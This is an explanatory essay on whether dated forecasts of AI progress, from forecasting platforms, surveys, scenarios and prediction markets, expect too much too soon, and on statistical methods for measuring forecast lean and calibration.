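# Do dated forecasts of AI progress expect too much, too soon?

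## What dated AI forecasts are and what it means to overpredict

A dated forecast of AI progress is a statement, usually with a probability attached, about what AI systems will be able to do, or what people will be doing with them, by a particular date. Enough of those dates have passed to check a fair number of forecasts, and some expected too little progress while others expected too much. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that a panel of people with strong forecasting records had given this only a 2.3% chance in 2022. In a survey about the year 2025, the median respondent expected the best AI score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, to reach 88%. The final score was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, a research group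 that analysed the answers.

The olympiad panel underpredicted, because it expected less change by a given date than occurred, while the survey respondents overpredicted, because they expected more. The question is whether overprediction is the usual error, and in particular whether forecasts have overestimated the probability that X will happen by date Y.

### Deadline, numeric and date questions

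Metaculus, an online platform that collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters and keeps their scores, takes questions in three general forms.

A deadline question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, for example, whether OpenAI will raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from "low" to "medium" during 2025. A numeric question asks what value a quantity will have on a stated date, such as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. A date question asks when something will happen, for example, in which year an AI system will win gold at the mathematical olympiad. People answer a deadline question with one probability. For the other two kinds, Metaculus users draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible values or dates.

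A spread over dates already contains an answer to every deadline question about the same event. To get it, add up the probability on all the dates up to the deadline. Suppose a forecaster spreads belief about some AI milestone like this:

| Year in which it happens | Probability | Probability that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 20% | 45% |
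| 2030 | 15% | 60% |
| Later, or never | 40% | |

This forecaster's median year is 2030, the first year in which the running total passes 50%. A journalist might well report the forecast as "AI will do this by 2030", which leaves out the 40% chance the forecaster gives to 2030 ending without it. If 2030 did end without it, that would be weak evidence that the forecaster was mistaken.

Numeric forecasts convert in much the same way. If forecasters give an 83% probability that a quantity will end the year below 136, they give a 17% probability that it will end the year at 136 or more. For a record score, which never falls, that is also the probability of reaching 136 at any point in the year. A share price can rise above 136 in March and fall back below it by December, so the probability that it reaches 136 during the year should be higher than the probability that it ends the year at 136 or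 more. A single best guess converts poorly, because a forecast of 88% does not show how likely the forecaster thought a score of 85% was. Readers can check afterwards whether the guess was too high or too low, but not whether the forecaster gave any particular deadline too much probability.

### Resolution and aggregate forecasts

A question's resolution is the ruling on what happened, and on Metaculus only administrators can issue it. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as "yes" or "no", as ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts, or as annulled if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count toward anyone's score. One AI question that ended without an answer came from the same 2025 survey. It was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk that its models manipulate people's opinions, but OpenAI dropped the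 category from its framework in April.

Administrators follow a question's written text as far as they can, so a development can meet the question's intent and still not count. Metaculus warns that a demanding standard of proof makes "no" a more likely outcome. When a question depends on a test, someone also has to run the test. Epoch AI notes that the 2025 result for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better if someone had tested them.

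Most of the forecasts worth checking are aggregate forecasts, which combine many people's forecasts into one, often by taking the median. If three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, because their separate mistakes partly cancel. Taking the median does not remove a mistake that everyone shares. If the whole crowd expects AI to progress faster than it does, the median will have the same bias, so a lean in one direction deserves its own check even where the crowd looks accurate overall.

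The strong forecasters in the olympiad example were superforecasters, people picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They earned that record mostly on questions outside AI, so it is unclear whether their accuracy carries over to AI.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasters who want questions with clear answers tend to ask about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. For instance, SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. Scores are easy to look up, but they can't exceed 100%, so a benchmark can't measure progress beyond that point.

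A time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by their organisation METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks in human working time, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

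By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

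A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. At that rate, someone who forecast half the true value would look badly wrong on a numeric question but would be less than four months off on a date question. Both descriptions are correct, so how wrong the forecast looks depends on which one a critic uses.

### Who makes dated forecasts, and what they gain

Users of forecasting platforms compete for rank, medals and sometimes cash. Metaculus scores forecasts so that users do best by entering the probability they actually believe. Not every platform does this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a scoring method that rewards inflated early probabilities on questions about whether something will happen. An early forecast makes up a large share of the final score if the event happens soon and the question closes on "yes", but only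 a small share if the question stays open for a long time. Users therefore gain by entering a high probability at first and lowering it later, so their early forecasts can show overprediction that doesn't reflect what they believed.

Traders on prediction markets put money behind their views. A Polymarket token pays one dollar if its stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*), so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. That reading holds only if the market is well calibrated, meaning that contracts at 62 cents resolve "yes" about 62% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) treats calibration as something to test market by market. A trader who believes the real chance is 40% can buy the opposite token for around 38 cents and expect 60 cents back. In theory, such trades push inflated prices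 down.

Surveyed experts have weaker or more mixed incentives. The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents to its 2025 survey through its social media posts and newsletter. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%, so they are hardly a random sample of people who know about AI.

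Scenario authors write a connected story of the future with dates in it. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*. Its predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. No scoring rule rewards scenario authors for accuracy, but they can gain readers and a reputation, and a vivid story can attract readers well before anyone can check its dates.

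Leaders of AI companies also make forecasts, and they make them to investors, customers and possible recruits. A bold date may help with all three groups. These leaders seldom attach a probability, which makes their forecasts the hardest to score fairly.

### A low base rate is not overprediction

People who argue about this record often confuse three claims: that most deadline questions resolve "no", that forecasters give "yes" too much probability, and that AI progress is slow. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

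Most deadline questions resolve "no". The share of comparable questions that resolve "yes" is called the base rate, and Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put it at roughly 30% for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. They also had AI agents write 1,499 new questions, mostly about regulation, markets, courts and diplomacy, and 436 of them (29.1%) resolved "yes". The similar rates suggest that the low figure has little to do with AI as a subject. Question writers tend to ask whether something will change, and most things don't change within a few months.

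Forecasters overpredict when the average probability they give to "yes" is higher than the share of questions that resolve "yes". The lean toward yes is the first number minus the second. Suppose 27 of 100 questions resolve "yes". If the average forecast was 27%, the lean is zero and the forecasters were not biased, because they expected 73 of the events not to happen. If the average was 40%, they expected 40 events and got 27, so they leaned toward yes by 13 points. If it was 15%, they leaned toward no by 12 points, even though most of the events didn't happen.

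A tally of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The AI Forecast Ledger is a site that logs what it calls the loudest public predictions. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by September 2026 and marked one as a hit. If each of the five speakers had meant "a 20% chance", one hit is exactly what we would expect. They almost certainly meant more than that, but we can't tell from the tally how much more, and five predictions chosen for being loud are a poor sample.

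You can learn almost nothing about the speed of AI progress from the base rate of "yes" resolutions, because question writers choose the thresholds. The best OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% between the 2025 survey and the end of that year. A question asking whether it would reach 80% by then would have resolved "no" despite the very fast improvement, while one asking about 70% would have resolved "yes". Writers who raise the threshold as systems improve can keep the base rate near 30% indefinitely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts over the preceding 18 months and concluded that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, and that mostly just the company leaders had expected too much. His conclusion is about pace, so it is consistent with many questions resolving "no".

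### Capability and deployment

It also matters whether a forecast is about a capability milestone or a deployment milestone, because years can pass between the two. A capability milestone is reached when an AI system can do something in a test or demonstration, such as read chest scans as accurately as a radiologist. A deployment milestone is reached when AI is used, sold, permitted or relied on in the world, for example when hospitals stop hiring radiologists.

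METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, while most employees know their projects well. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also tidy, with results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The November 2026 update supports this. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

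Forecasters may do worse on deployment than on capability, but not always because they expect deployment too soon. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them on technical questions and have done worse on politics, the economy and culture. Yet respondents to the 2025 survey expected much less AI revenue than the companies went on to earn, and revenue is about as direct a measure of deployment as there is. Some questions also involve both capability and deployment. OpenAI's risk ratings, for example, describe what its models can do but change only when the company decides to change them.

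Whether forecasts run too high or too low matters to people who schedule safety work by expected dates. At the end of 2026, for example, a team might have to choose between spending three years on a thorough method for monitoring very capable AI systems and spending one year on a cruder method. It needs a method in place before the milestone in the table above, which the forecaster gave a 45% chance of being reached by the end of 2029. If such forecasts usually run 15 points too high, the better estimate is 30%, and the three-year method will probably be ready in time. If they usually run 15 points too low, the better estimate is 60%, and the team should start on the cruder method.

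## How to choose resolved forecasts and measure their lean

The team in the last example needed to know whether forecasts like the one it was considering run 15 points too high or 15 points too low. The arithmetic is short, and a spreadsheet can do nearly all of it. People mostly go wrong earlier, when they decide which forecasts to count.

### Count every question whose deadline has passed

The obvious sample is every question that has resolved. For deadline questions this is a bad sample, and the resulting error can be huge.

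Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening within 36 months, at a constant rate, and a forecaster correctly gives each one 50%. After 12 months, about 21 have happened (the chance that any one has not is 0.5 to the power of one-third, or 79%), and their questions have resolved "yes". The other 79 are still open, because a question can't resolve "no" until the full 36 months have passed. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions at this point finds 21 forecasts of 50% and 21 events, and wrongly concludes that the forecaster was 50 points too low.

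Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact odds of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed, then matched the outcomes. Earthquake forecasts are a real example. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year odds for California. It gave Ridgecrest less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 a sequence of up to magnitude 7.1 struck there. Counting the earthquakes so far makes the survey's odds look too low, but its forecasts run until 2038.

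A few such questions can distort a large sample. Of the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had answers on Metaculus in August 2024, Lehmann found 35 with deadlines still to come. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, but other people's datasets often don't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that early-resolved questions made up at least 3.8% of one published dataset and at least 10% of another.

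AI questions are especially prone to this bias because many are recent and have deadlines years away. Suppose an analyst adds the 21 early questions above to 100 questions whose deadlines have passed. Each of the 100 was forecast at 30%, and 30 of them resolved "yes". Across all 121 questions, the average forecast is 33% but 42% resolved "yes", so a flawless forecaster appears to lean toward "no" by 9 points.

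The remedy is to keep a question only if its deadline has passed, and to apply this rule even to questions that resolved "yes" long before the deadline. Paleka and colleagues give a more general rule that somebody must have been able to confirm any of the possible answers by now. Their rule also covers questions with reversed wording. "Will this record still stand in 2030?" can resolve "no" early but not "yes", so including early resolutions would make forecasts look too high.

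In December 2026, the rule leaves many one-year AI questions but very few five-year ones, and a lean measured on the short questions may not hold for the long ones. Researchers can use the long questions sooner by assuming that an event has the same chance of happening each month until it happens. A forecast of 50% within 36 months then becomes 21% within 12 months, which they can compare with what happened in the first year. This assumption is risky for AI. If a forecaster gave 50% but expected the milestone to need a model that nobody would train before the third year, the conversion still puts 21 percentage points in the first year, and the forecaster will wrongly seem to have expected the milestone too soon.

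Date questions are safer, because the forecaster has already spread probability over the years. The forecaster in the previous section's table gave the milestone a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2028. An analyst working on January 1, 2029 should record that 25% forecast and whether the milestone has happened, even if the date question is still open. Using only resolved date questions would recreate the trap, because the events that have happened are disproportionately the ones that came early.

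### Take each forecast at a fixed time

People revise forecasts, so a single question can have hundreds of them, and the lean depends on which one the analyst uses. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares markets about users' own futures with ordinary markets about outside events on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. In the main set of ordinary markets, the average price was 49.4% at the opening and 42.8% at the end, and 41.9% of the markets resolved "yes". The lean toward yes therefore fell from 7.5 points to 0.9.

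Most of the opening lean comes from Manifold's default opening price of 50%, which 90% of these markets used. Since the questions resolve "yes" 42% of the time, that price creates a lean of 8 points before anyone has made a forecast. This may also explain why *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that markets overestimate "yes" early on and that the error fades as they approach resolution.

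The last price before a market closes is a poor measure of lean. By the final day, people usually know the answer and the forecasts sit near 0% or 100%, so almost any crowd will look unbiased. Later prices can also be worse. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, a US exchange, and found that prices matched outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life but much less well close to expiry. In the Manifold study, the extra lean in markets about people's own goals was absent at the opening, appeared within a day and peaked in the week before close.

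For AI questions, an analyst can reasonably use the forecast from a set number of days after the question opens, long enough for a crowd to form, or from a set number of days before the deadline. Planners who need forecasts a year ahead should measure ones made that far in advance. The analyst should choose the point before seeing any results, and it must not depend on when the question actually ended.

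That last condition is easy to break. Suppose 100 questions open on January 1 with one-year deadlines. Each event has a 50% chance of happening by the deadline, at a constant rate, and the crowd always gives the correct probability. An analyst uses the forecast from halfway between each question's opening and its resolution. If the event happens in late February, that forecast dates from late January, when the crowd was still near 50%. If the event never happens, it dates from the end of June, when the correct probability had fallen to 29%. The forecasts average 35%, but 50 of the questions resolve "yes", so the analyst finds a 15-point lean toward "no" even though every forecast gave the correct probability.

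Taking every question still open at the end of June avoids the problem. About 71 remain, the crowd gives each a 29% chance, and about 21 of them, or 29%, happen. Averaging each question's forecasts over the whole time it was actually open does not avoid the problem, because the average still includes the low late forecasts from questions that ran to the deadline.

### Voided questions, wrong rulings and the choice of subject

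Some questions never get a usable answer. Bosse and colleagues put the annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, which is high enough to affect the measured lean. Suppose 100 questions have an average forecast of 35%, administrators annul 8 of them, and 27 of the other 92 resolve "yes". If the annulled questions also had an average forecast of 35%, the lean on the scored questions is about 6 points. The lean on all 100 would be 8 points if the eight annulled questions had resolved "no", and zero if they had resolved "yes".

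Annulling questions can also bias the results. Metaculus warns about questions that have no clear way to resolve "no" and so can realistically end only in "yes" or annulment. Dropping the annulled ones leaves only "yes" answers and makes forecasters look too cautious. Leaving out overdue questions that nobody has ruled on probably has the same effect, because most of the missing answers are "no". Someone usually asks for a ruling when an event happens, but a question about an event that didn't happen can stay unresolved for years. An analysis should list both groups and show how far they could change the result. Chen and colleagues did this for cancelled markets, which they excluded from the main sample and then added back as a check.

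Wrong rulings distort the measured lean less. An expert rechecked 100 of the answers that AI agents gave in the study by Bosse and colleagues and found one false "yes", one false "no" and two questions that the agents should have annulled. If rulings are wrong for one in 20 questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one in 20 whose correct answer is "no", a true "yes" share of 30% will appear as 32%, because there are more "no" answers to get wrong. Any lean toward yes will then look two percentage points smaller than it is.

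Question writers' choice of subjects can matter more than all of this. Paleka and colleagues note that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, come from a single database of armed conflicts. Metaculus's AI questions are more varied, with subjects including AI legislation, company strategy, hardware, funding and the popularity of research fields. A lean measured over all of them is an average that depends on the writers' mix of subjects. Opposite errors can cancel in that average, as Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* when he split the questions by category. But the categories should be fixed in advance, because someone who tries enough ways to divide 60 questions will eventually find a group with a large lean.

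Analysts shouldn't fill gaps by writing questions after the fact. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions drawn from them have too many "yes" answers and tend to be absurdly specific. One dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. AI questions written from launch announcements would make past forecasters seem to have badly underestimated progress.

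### Compute the lean and compare it with luck

With the sample fixed, the lean toward yes for *n* questions is

lean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*)/*n* − (number of "yes" resolutions)/*n*

where *p*₁ is the forecast for question 1, and so on. In questions where "yes" would mean less AI progress, an analyst who wants to measure overprediction should reverse both the forecast and the answer. A 10% forecast that no system will pass a test by June is a 90% forecast that some system will.

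Suppose 20 questions each have a forecast of 40%. The expected number of "yes" resolutions is 8, but only 5 occur, so the lean is 40% minus 25%, or 15 points. That is large, but with only 20 questions it could be due to chance. If each event really had a 40% chance and the events were independent, the probability of exactly *k* "yes" resolutions would be C(20, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 20. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 5 gives about 0.13, so an unbiased forecaster would see 5 or fewer "yes" resolutions about one time in eight.

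Anyone who would have been equally interested in a lean toward no should also count outcomes equally far in the other direction. The probability of 11 or more is also about 0.13, so luck produces a gap this large in either direction about a quarter of the time. With 80 questions and 20 "yes" resolutions, the lean is still 15 points, but the probability of 20 or fewer drops to about 0.004.

Real forecasts differ from question to question, and then the count of "yes" resolutions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. The name is worse than the thing. It is the distribution of a total when each event has its own probability, and an analyst can build it by adding one question at a time. To end up with *k* "yes" resolutions after adding a question, either there were already *k* and the new one resolves "no", or there were *k* − 1 and it resolves "yes":

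new P(*k*) = old P(*k*) × (1 − *p*) + old P(*k* − 1) × *p*

Suppose three questions have forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%. With only the first question, the chance of no "yes" is 0.90 and the chance of one is 0.10. Adding the second gives 0.63 for none, 0.34 for one and 0.03 for two. Adding the third gives 0.126, 0.572, 0.278 and 0.024 for zero to three. The expected number of "yes" outcomes is the sum of the forecasts, 1.2. The variance, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions, where *p* is the forecast for each.

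Forecasts close to 0% or 100% add little to the variance in the number of "yes" resolutions, so replacing individual forecasts with their average loses information. Suppose that ten of the 20 questions had forecasts of 10% and ten had 70%. They still average 40% and imply 8 "yes" resolutions, but the probability of 5 or fewer is 0.07, compared with 0.13 if every forecast were 40%. The more confident forecasts make the same shortfall harder to attribute to luck.

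### Why AI questions carry less evidence than their number suggests

The calculations above assume independent events, but AI questions are rarely independent. One strong model can pass a dozen benchmark thresholds in the week of its release, and a chip shortage could delay as many. Some questions nearly duplicate each other, such as whether the best score on the same test will reach 70%, 80% or 90%.

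For example, suppose each year is equally likely to be fast or slow for AI, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Each of 20 milestones has a 60% chance of happening in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one, so the right forecast for each is 40%. Five or fewer happen in 80% of slow years and almost never in fast ones. The overall chance of five or fewer is therefore 40%, rather than the one in eight it seemed to be.

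If any two outcomes have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions measure the lean about as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In the example *r* is one-sixth, so the 20 questions are equivalent to about five independent ones, and even a thousand from that year would be equivalent to only about six. The analyst therefore needs answers from more years, and preferably forecasts made on different dates too. Paleka and colleagues recommend both, and give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about US politics in 2025, where a single election outcome affected a large share of the answers.

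Published analyses often treat related questions as independent. When Metaculus simulated how much luck could affect its scores on 64 AI questions, it assumed that each would resolve independently, which makes the range of possible luck too narrow. A better method is to group questions that share a benchmark, a company or a year, then resample whole groups at random to see how far the lean moves.

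A large volume of data does not solve the problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fitted calibration lines to 58.7 million trades on Kalshi and found large differences between subject areas. But roughly half of the variation between the fitted slopes was noise once the analysis accounted for trades on the same event sharing an outcome. Similarly, an AI dataset with 60 questions and thousands of forecasts still has at most 60 outcomes.

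### Separate a lean from timidity

A forecaster can lean toward yes without expecting too much change. Suppose that 80 of 100 events have a true chance of 10% and the other 20 have a true chance of 90%. A cautious forecaster can tell the two groups apart but avoids extreme probabilities, and gives 25% to the unlikely events and 75% to the likely ones. The average forecast is 35%, but on average 26 of the events happen (8 from the large group and 18 from the small one), so the lean toward yes is 9 points.

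The direction of this forecaster's lean comes entirely from the mix of questions, not from a preference for change. With 80 likely events and 20 unlikely ones, the same habit would give an average forecast of 65% when 74% of the questions resolve "yes", a 9-point lean toward no. Since most deadline questions resolve "no", forecasts that stay too close to 50% will usually lean toward yes on any subject.

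The way to tell the two apart is to fit a line that relates the forecasts to the outcomes:

logit(probability of "yes") = *a* + *b* × logit(forecast)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. Using it keeps the fitted probabilities between 0% and 100%. For the timid forecaster, the values are:

| Number of events | Forecast | True chance | Logit of forecast | Logit of true chance |
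|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25% | 10% | −1.10 | −2.20 |
| 20 | 75% | 90% | 1.10 | 2.20 |

Each true logit is exactly twice the forecast logit, so *b* is 2 and *a* is 0. With real outcomes, nobody knows the true chances, so a logistic regression finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed answers most likely.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain how doctors use these two numbers to check medical risk predictions. Forecasts are too moderate if the slope *b* is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1. A negative intercept *a* means overestimation. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), which uses the same shift-and-stretch formula, points out that the method doesn't depend on how the forecasts were made. It therefore works equally well for a crowd, an expert panel or a single pundit who gives probabilities.

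A forecaster who expects too much change, but is neither timid nor rash, has a slope of 1 and a negative intercept. With *a* at −0.5, events forecast at 25% happen 17% of the time, those forecast at 50% happen 38% of the time, and those forecast at 75% happen 65% of the time. Even the events this forecaster thought likely happen less often than forecast, whereas the timid forecaster's likely events happen more often than forecast.

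Statisticians use *a* for two different intercepts, one estimated with the slope fixed at 1 and the other estimated together with the slope. For the timid forecaster, the fixed-slope intercept is about −0.52, which looks like a tendency to overpredict, while the free-slope intercept is zero. The fixed-slope intercept is the lean in other units. The free-slope intercept reflects how often events forecast at 50% happen, and timidity has no effect at 50%, so it is the one to use here.

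Fixing the slope or leaving it free sometimes makes little difference to the intercept. The worked example that accompanies *Calibration* tests a formula for the risk of ovarian cancer on 360 patients. The average predicted risk was 30.8%, but 40% of the patients had a malignant tumour, a lean of about 9 points toward no. The slope was 1.01, and the intercept was 0.87 with the slope fixed and 0.89 with it free. The predictions were therefore too low across the board rather than too moderate.

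Long-range forecasts tend to be underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, the average slope on Kalshi rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Political markets were even more underconfident, with a slope of 1.83 a week before the answer. At that slope, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%, ignoring the intercept. If AI forecasts behave similarly, underconfidence alone would produce a modest lean toward yes on distant questions, so a critic who blames hype also needs to show a negative intercept.

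If every forecast in the sample is 40%, no method can separate *a* from *b*. If all of them lie between 3% and 20%, the intercept depends on extending the line to 50%, where there is no data. To trace a full curve of outcomes against forecasts, Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 events that happened and 200 that did not. If 30% of questions resolve "yes", that takes about 670 questions, more than ten times the 64 in the Metaculus analysis. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to fit only the intercept and slope in smaller samples, but with a few dozen correlated AI questions, even those two estimates will be rough.

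A lean that comes from timidity still misleads people. A planner who reads 25% when the true chance is 10% will prepare too much for that event, whatever the forecaster's attitude to AI. But subtracting 9 points from every forecast would be the wrong correction, because it would lower the 75% forecasts to 66% when they should rise to 90%. The fitted line gives a better correction, which a later section explains.

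### Find where the true value fell

Numeric questions have no "yes" to count, so they need a different measure. The simplest is the true value's position in the forecast distribution, which is the share of probability the forecaster put below that value. If a forecaster gave an 83% chance to a score below 136 and the score was 136, the position is 0.83. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform.

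For a calibrated forecaster, positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. The positions cluster near 0 if forecasters expect too much progress and near 1 if they expect too little. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the histogram of these positions as usually triangular when forecasts are biased. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a U-shaped histogram means the forecast distributions were too narrow, so too many true values fell at both ends, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide.

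Positions have no units, so an analyst can combine revenue in dollars with benchmark scores in per cent. They are also useful when scores are close to their maximum, where a small difference can be a real surprise. If a forecaster's median was 95% and they gave only a 5% chance to anything above 98%, a score of 98% has a position of 0.95, even though it is only three percentage points above the median. The analyst first has to reverse measures where a lower number means more progress, such as error rates, as Prieto did.

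A quick summary is the average position minus one half. Say ten questions have positions of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.90. The average is 0.36, which suggests that forecasters expected too much. If the ten questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.09 around 0.5, and a value this low would come up about 6% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Formal tests compare the whole set of positions with an even spread, but they generally assume independence too, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* cautions that errors in forecasts made on the same date may be correlated.

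When the result is a count, it covers a range of positions, and the analyst picks a random point in that range. If a forecaster gave 40% to fewer than three new laws and 25% to exactly three, a result of three covers the range from 0.40 to 0.65. A result beyond the end of a question's scale also has no exact position. If a crowd put 1% above the upper limit and the result landed there, its position is somewhere above 0.99.

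Many surveys ask only for a best guess. The analyst can still check how often the true value exceeded the median guess, which should be about half the time. The spread of the guesses can't serve as a forecast distribution, because it measures how much respondents disagree with each other rather than how uncertain each one is. Respondents who all expect 88% may each think that anything from 70% to 95% is possible.

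If a scenario has several dated steps, a pace multiplier (the speed of actual progress divided by the forecast speed) is easier to interpret than a list of positions.

### What a Brier score leaves out

Most reports on forecasting give a Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and random numbers average 0.33, as Metaculus explains. The score rewards honest probabilities and works well for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions, but it is a poor way to find a lean.

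Squaring removes the direction of the error, so a forecast 20 points too high costs exactly as much as one 20 points too low. It also makes small biases almost invisible. If an event's true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening and a forecaster gives each one 15%. This forecaster expects three times as many events as will happen, yet the 10-point lean raises the expected score by just 0.01, from the 0.0475 that someone who knew the exact odds would get to 0.0575. Both scores look much better than the 0.25 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on coin tosses, but only because unlikely events are easier to score well on.

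Luck can easily outweigh a difference that small. The crowd's forecasts on those 64 AI questions had a Brier score of 0.207, and in Metaculus's simulation a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse nearly a quarter of the time. The continuous ranked probability score, the usual score for numeric questions, amounts to averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?"), so it also doesn't show which side the error was on.

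A forecaster with a lean can be more useful than one without. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who gave every question 30% has no lean and a Brier score of 0.21. Another who gave 90% to the 30 events that happened and 20% to the 70 that didn't has an 11-point lean toward yes, but a better score of 0.03. Paleka and colleagues give an extreme case from a papal election. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope has no lean, but readers learn nothing from the forecasts about who will win.

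## What forecasting platforms and prediction markets show

Prediction markets have settled hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no questions, but only a small fraction are about AI. The record on all subjects is still useful to read first because it shows whether crowds generally lean toward yes, and on which kinds of questions they do so most.

### Most contracts resolve "no", and most prices allow for it

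By the end of 2025, 38.2% of resolved Polymarket contracts on sports, cryptocurrency and politics had resolved "yes", according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. The share was 30.7% for politics alone. On Kalshi, the share of "yes" resolutions ranged from 24.0% for weather to 41.3% for sports.

These shares depend heavily on how a platform divides its questions. "Who will win the Super Bowl?" gives each of 32 teams its own contract, so 31 of them must resolve "no". Deadlines have a similar effect. Polymarket often lists one event with many dates, which *Whether Is Not When* (2026) calls a deadline ladder. Polymarket's question on when the US would strike Iran had 63 dates. Every date that passes without a strike adds a "no", and one strike turns all the remaining dates into "yes".

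A ladder can also produce a large lean from a single event. On February 21, 2026, traders gave a strike a 20% chance by February 28, 63% by March 31 and 75% by December 31. The strike came on February 28, within all three deadlines. Scoring the contracts as three separate questions gives an average forecast of 53% and a "yes" share of 100%, a 47-point lean toward no. If no strike had come by December 31, the same prices would have shown a 53-point lean toward yes.

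Polymarket's prices seem to have only a slight upward bias. Alex McCullough, who built a public dashboard of the platform's results, told Polymarket's blog that traders typically overestimate an event's probability by one or two points, according to ForkLog's *Polymarket's Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert*.

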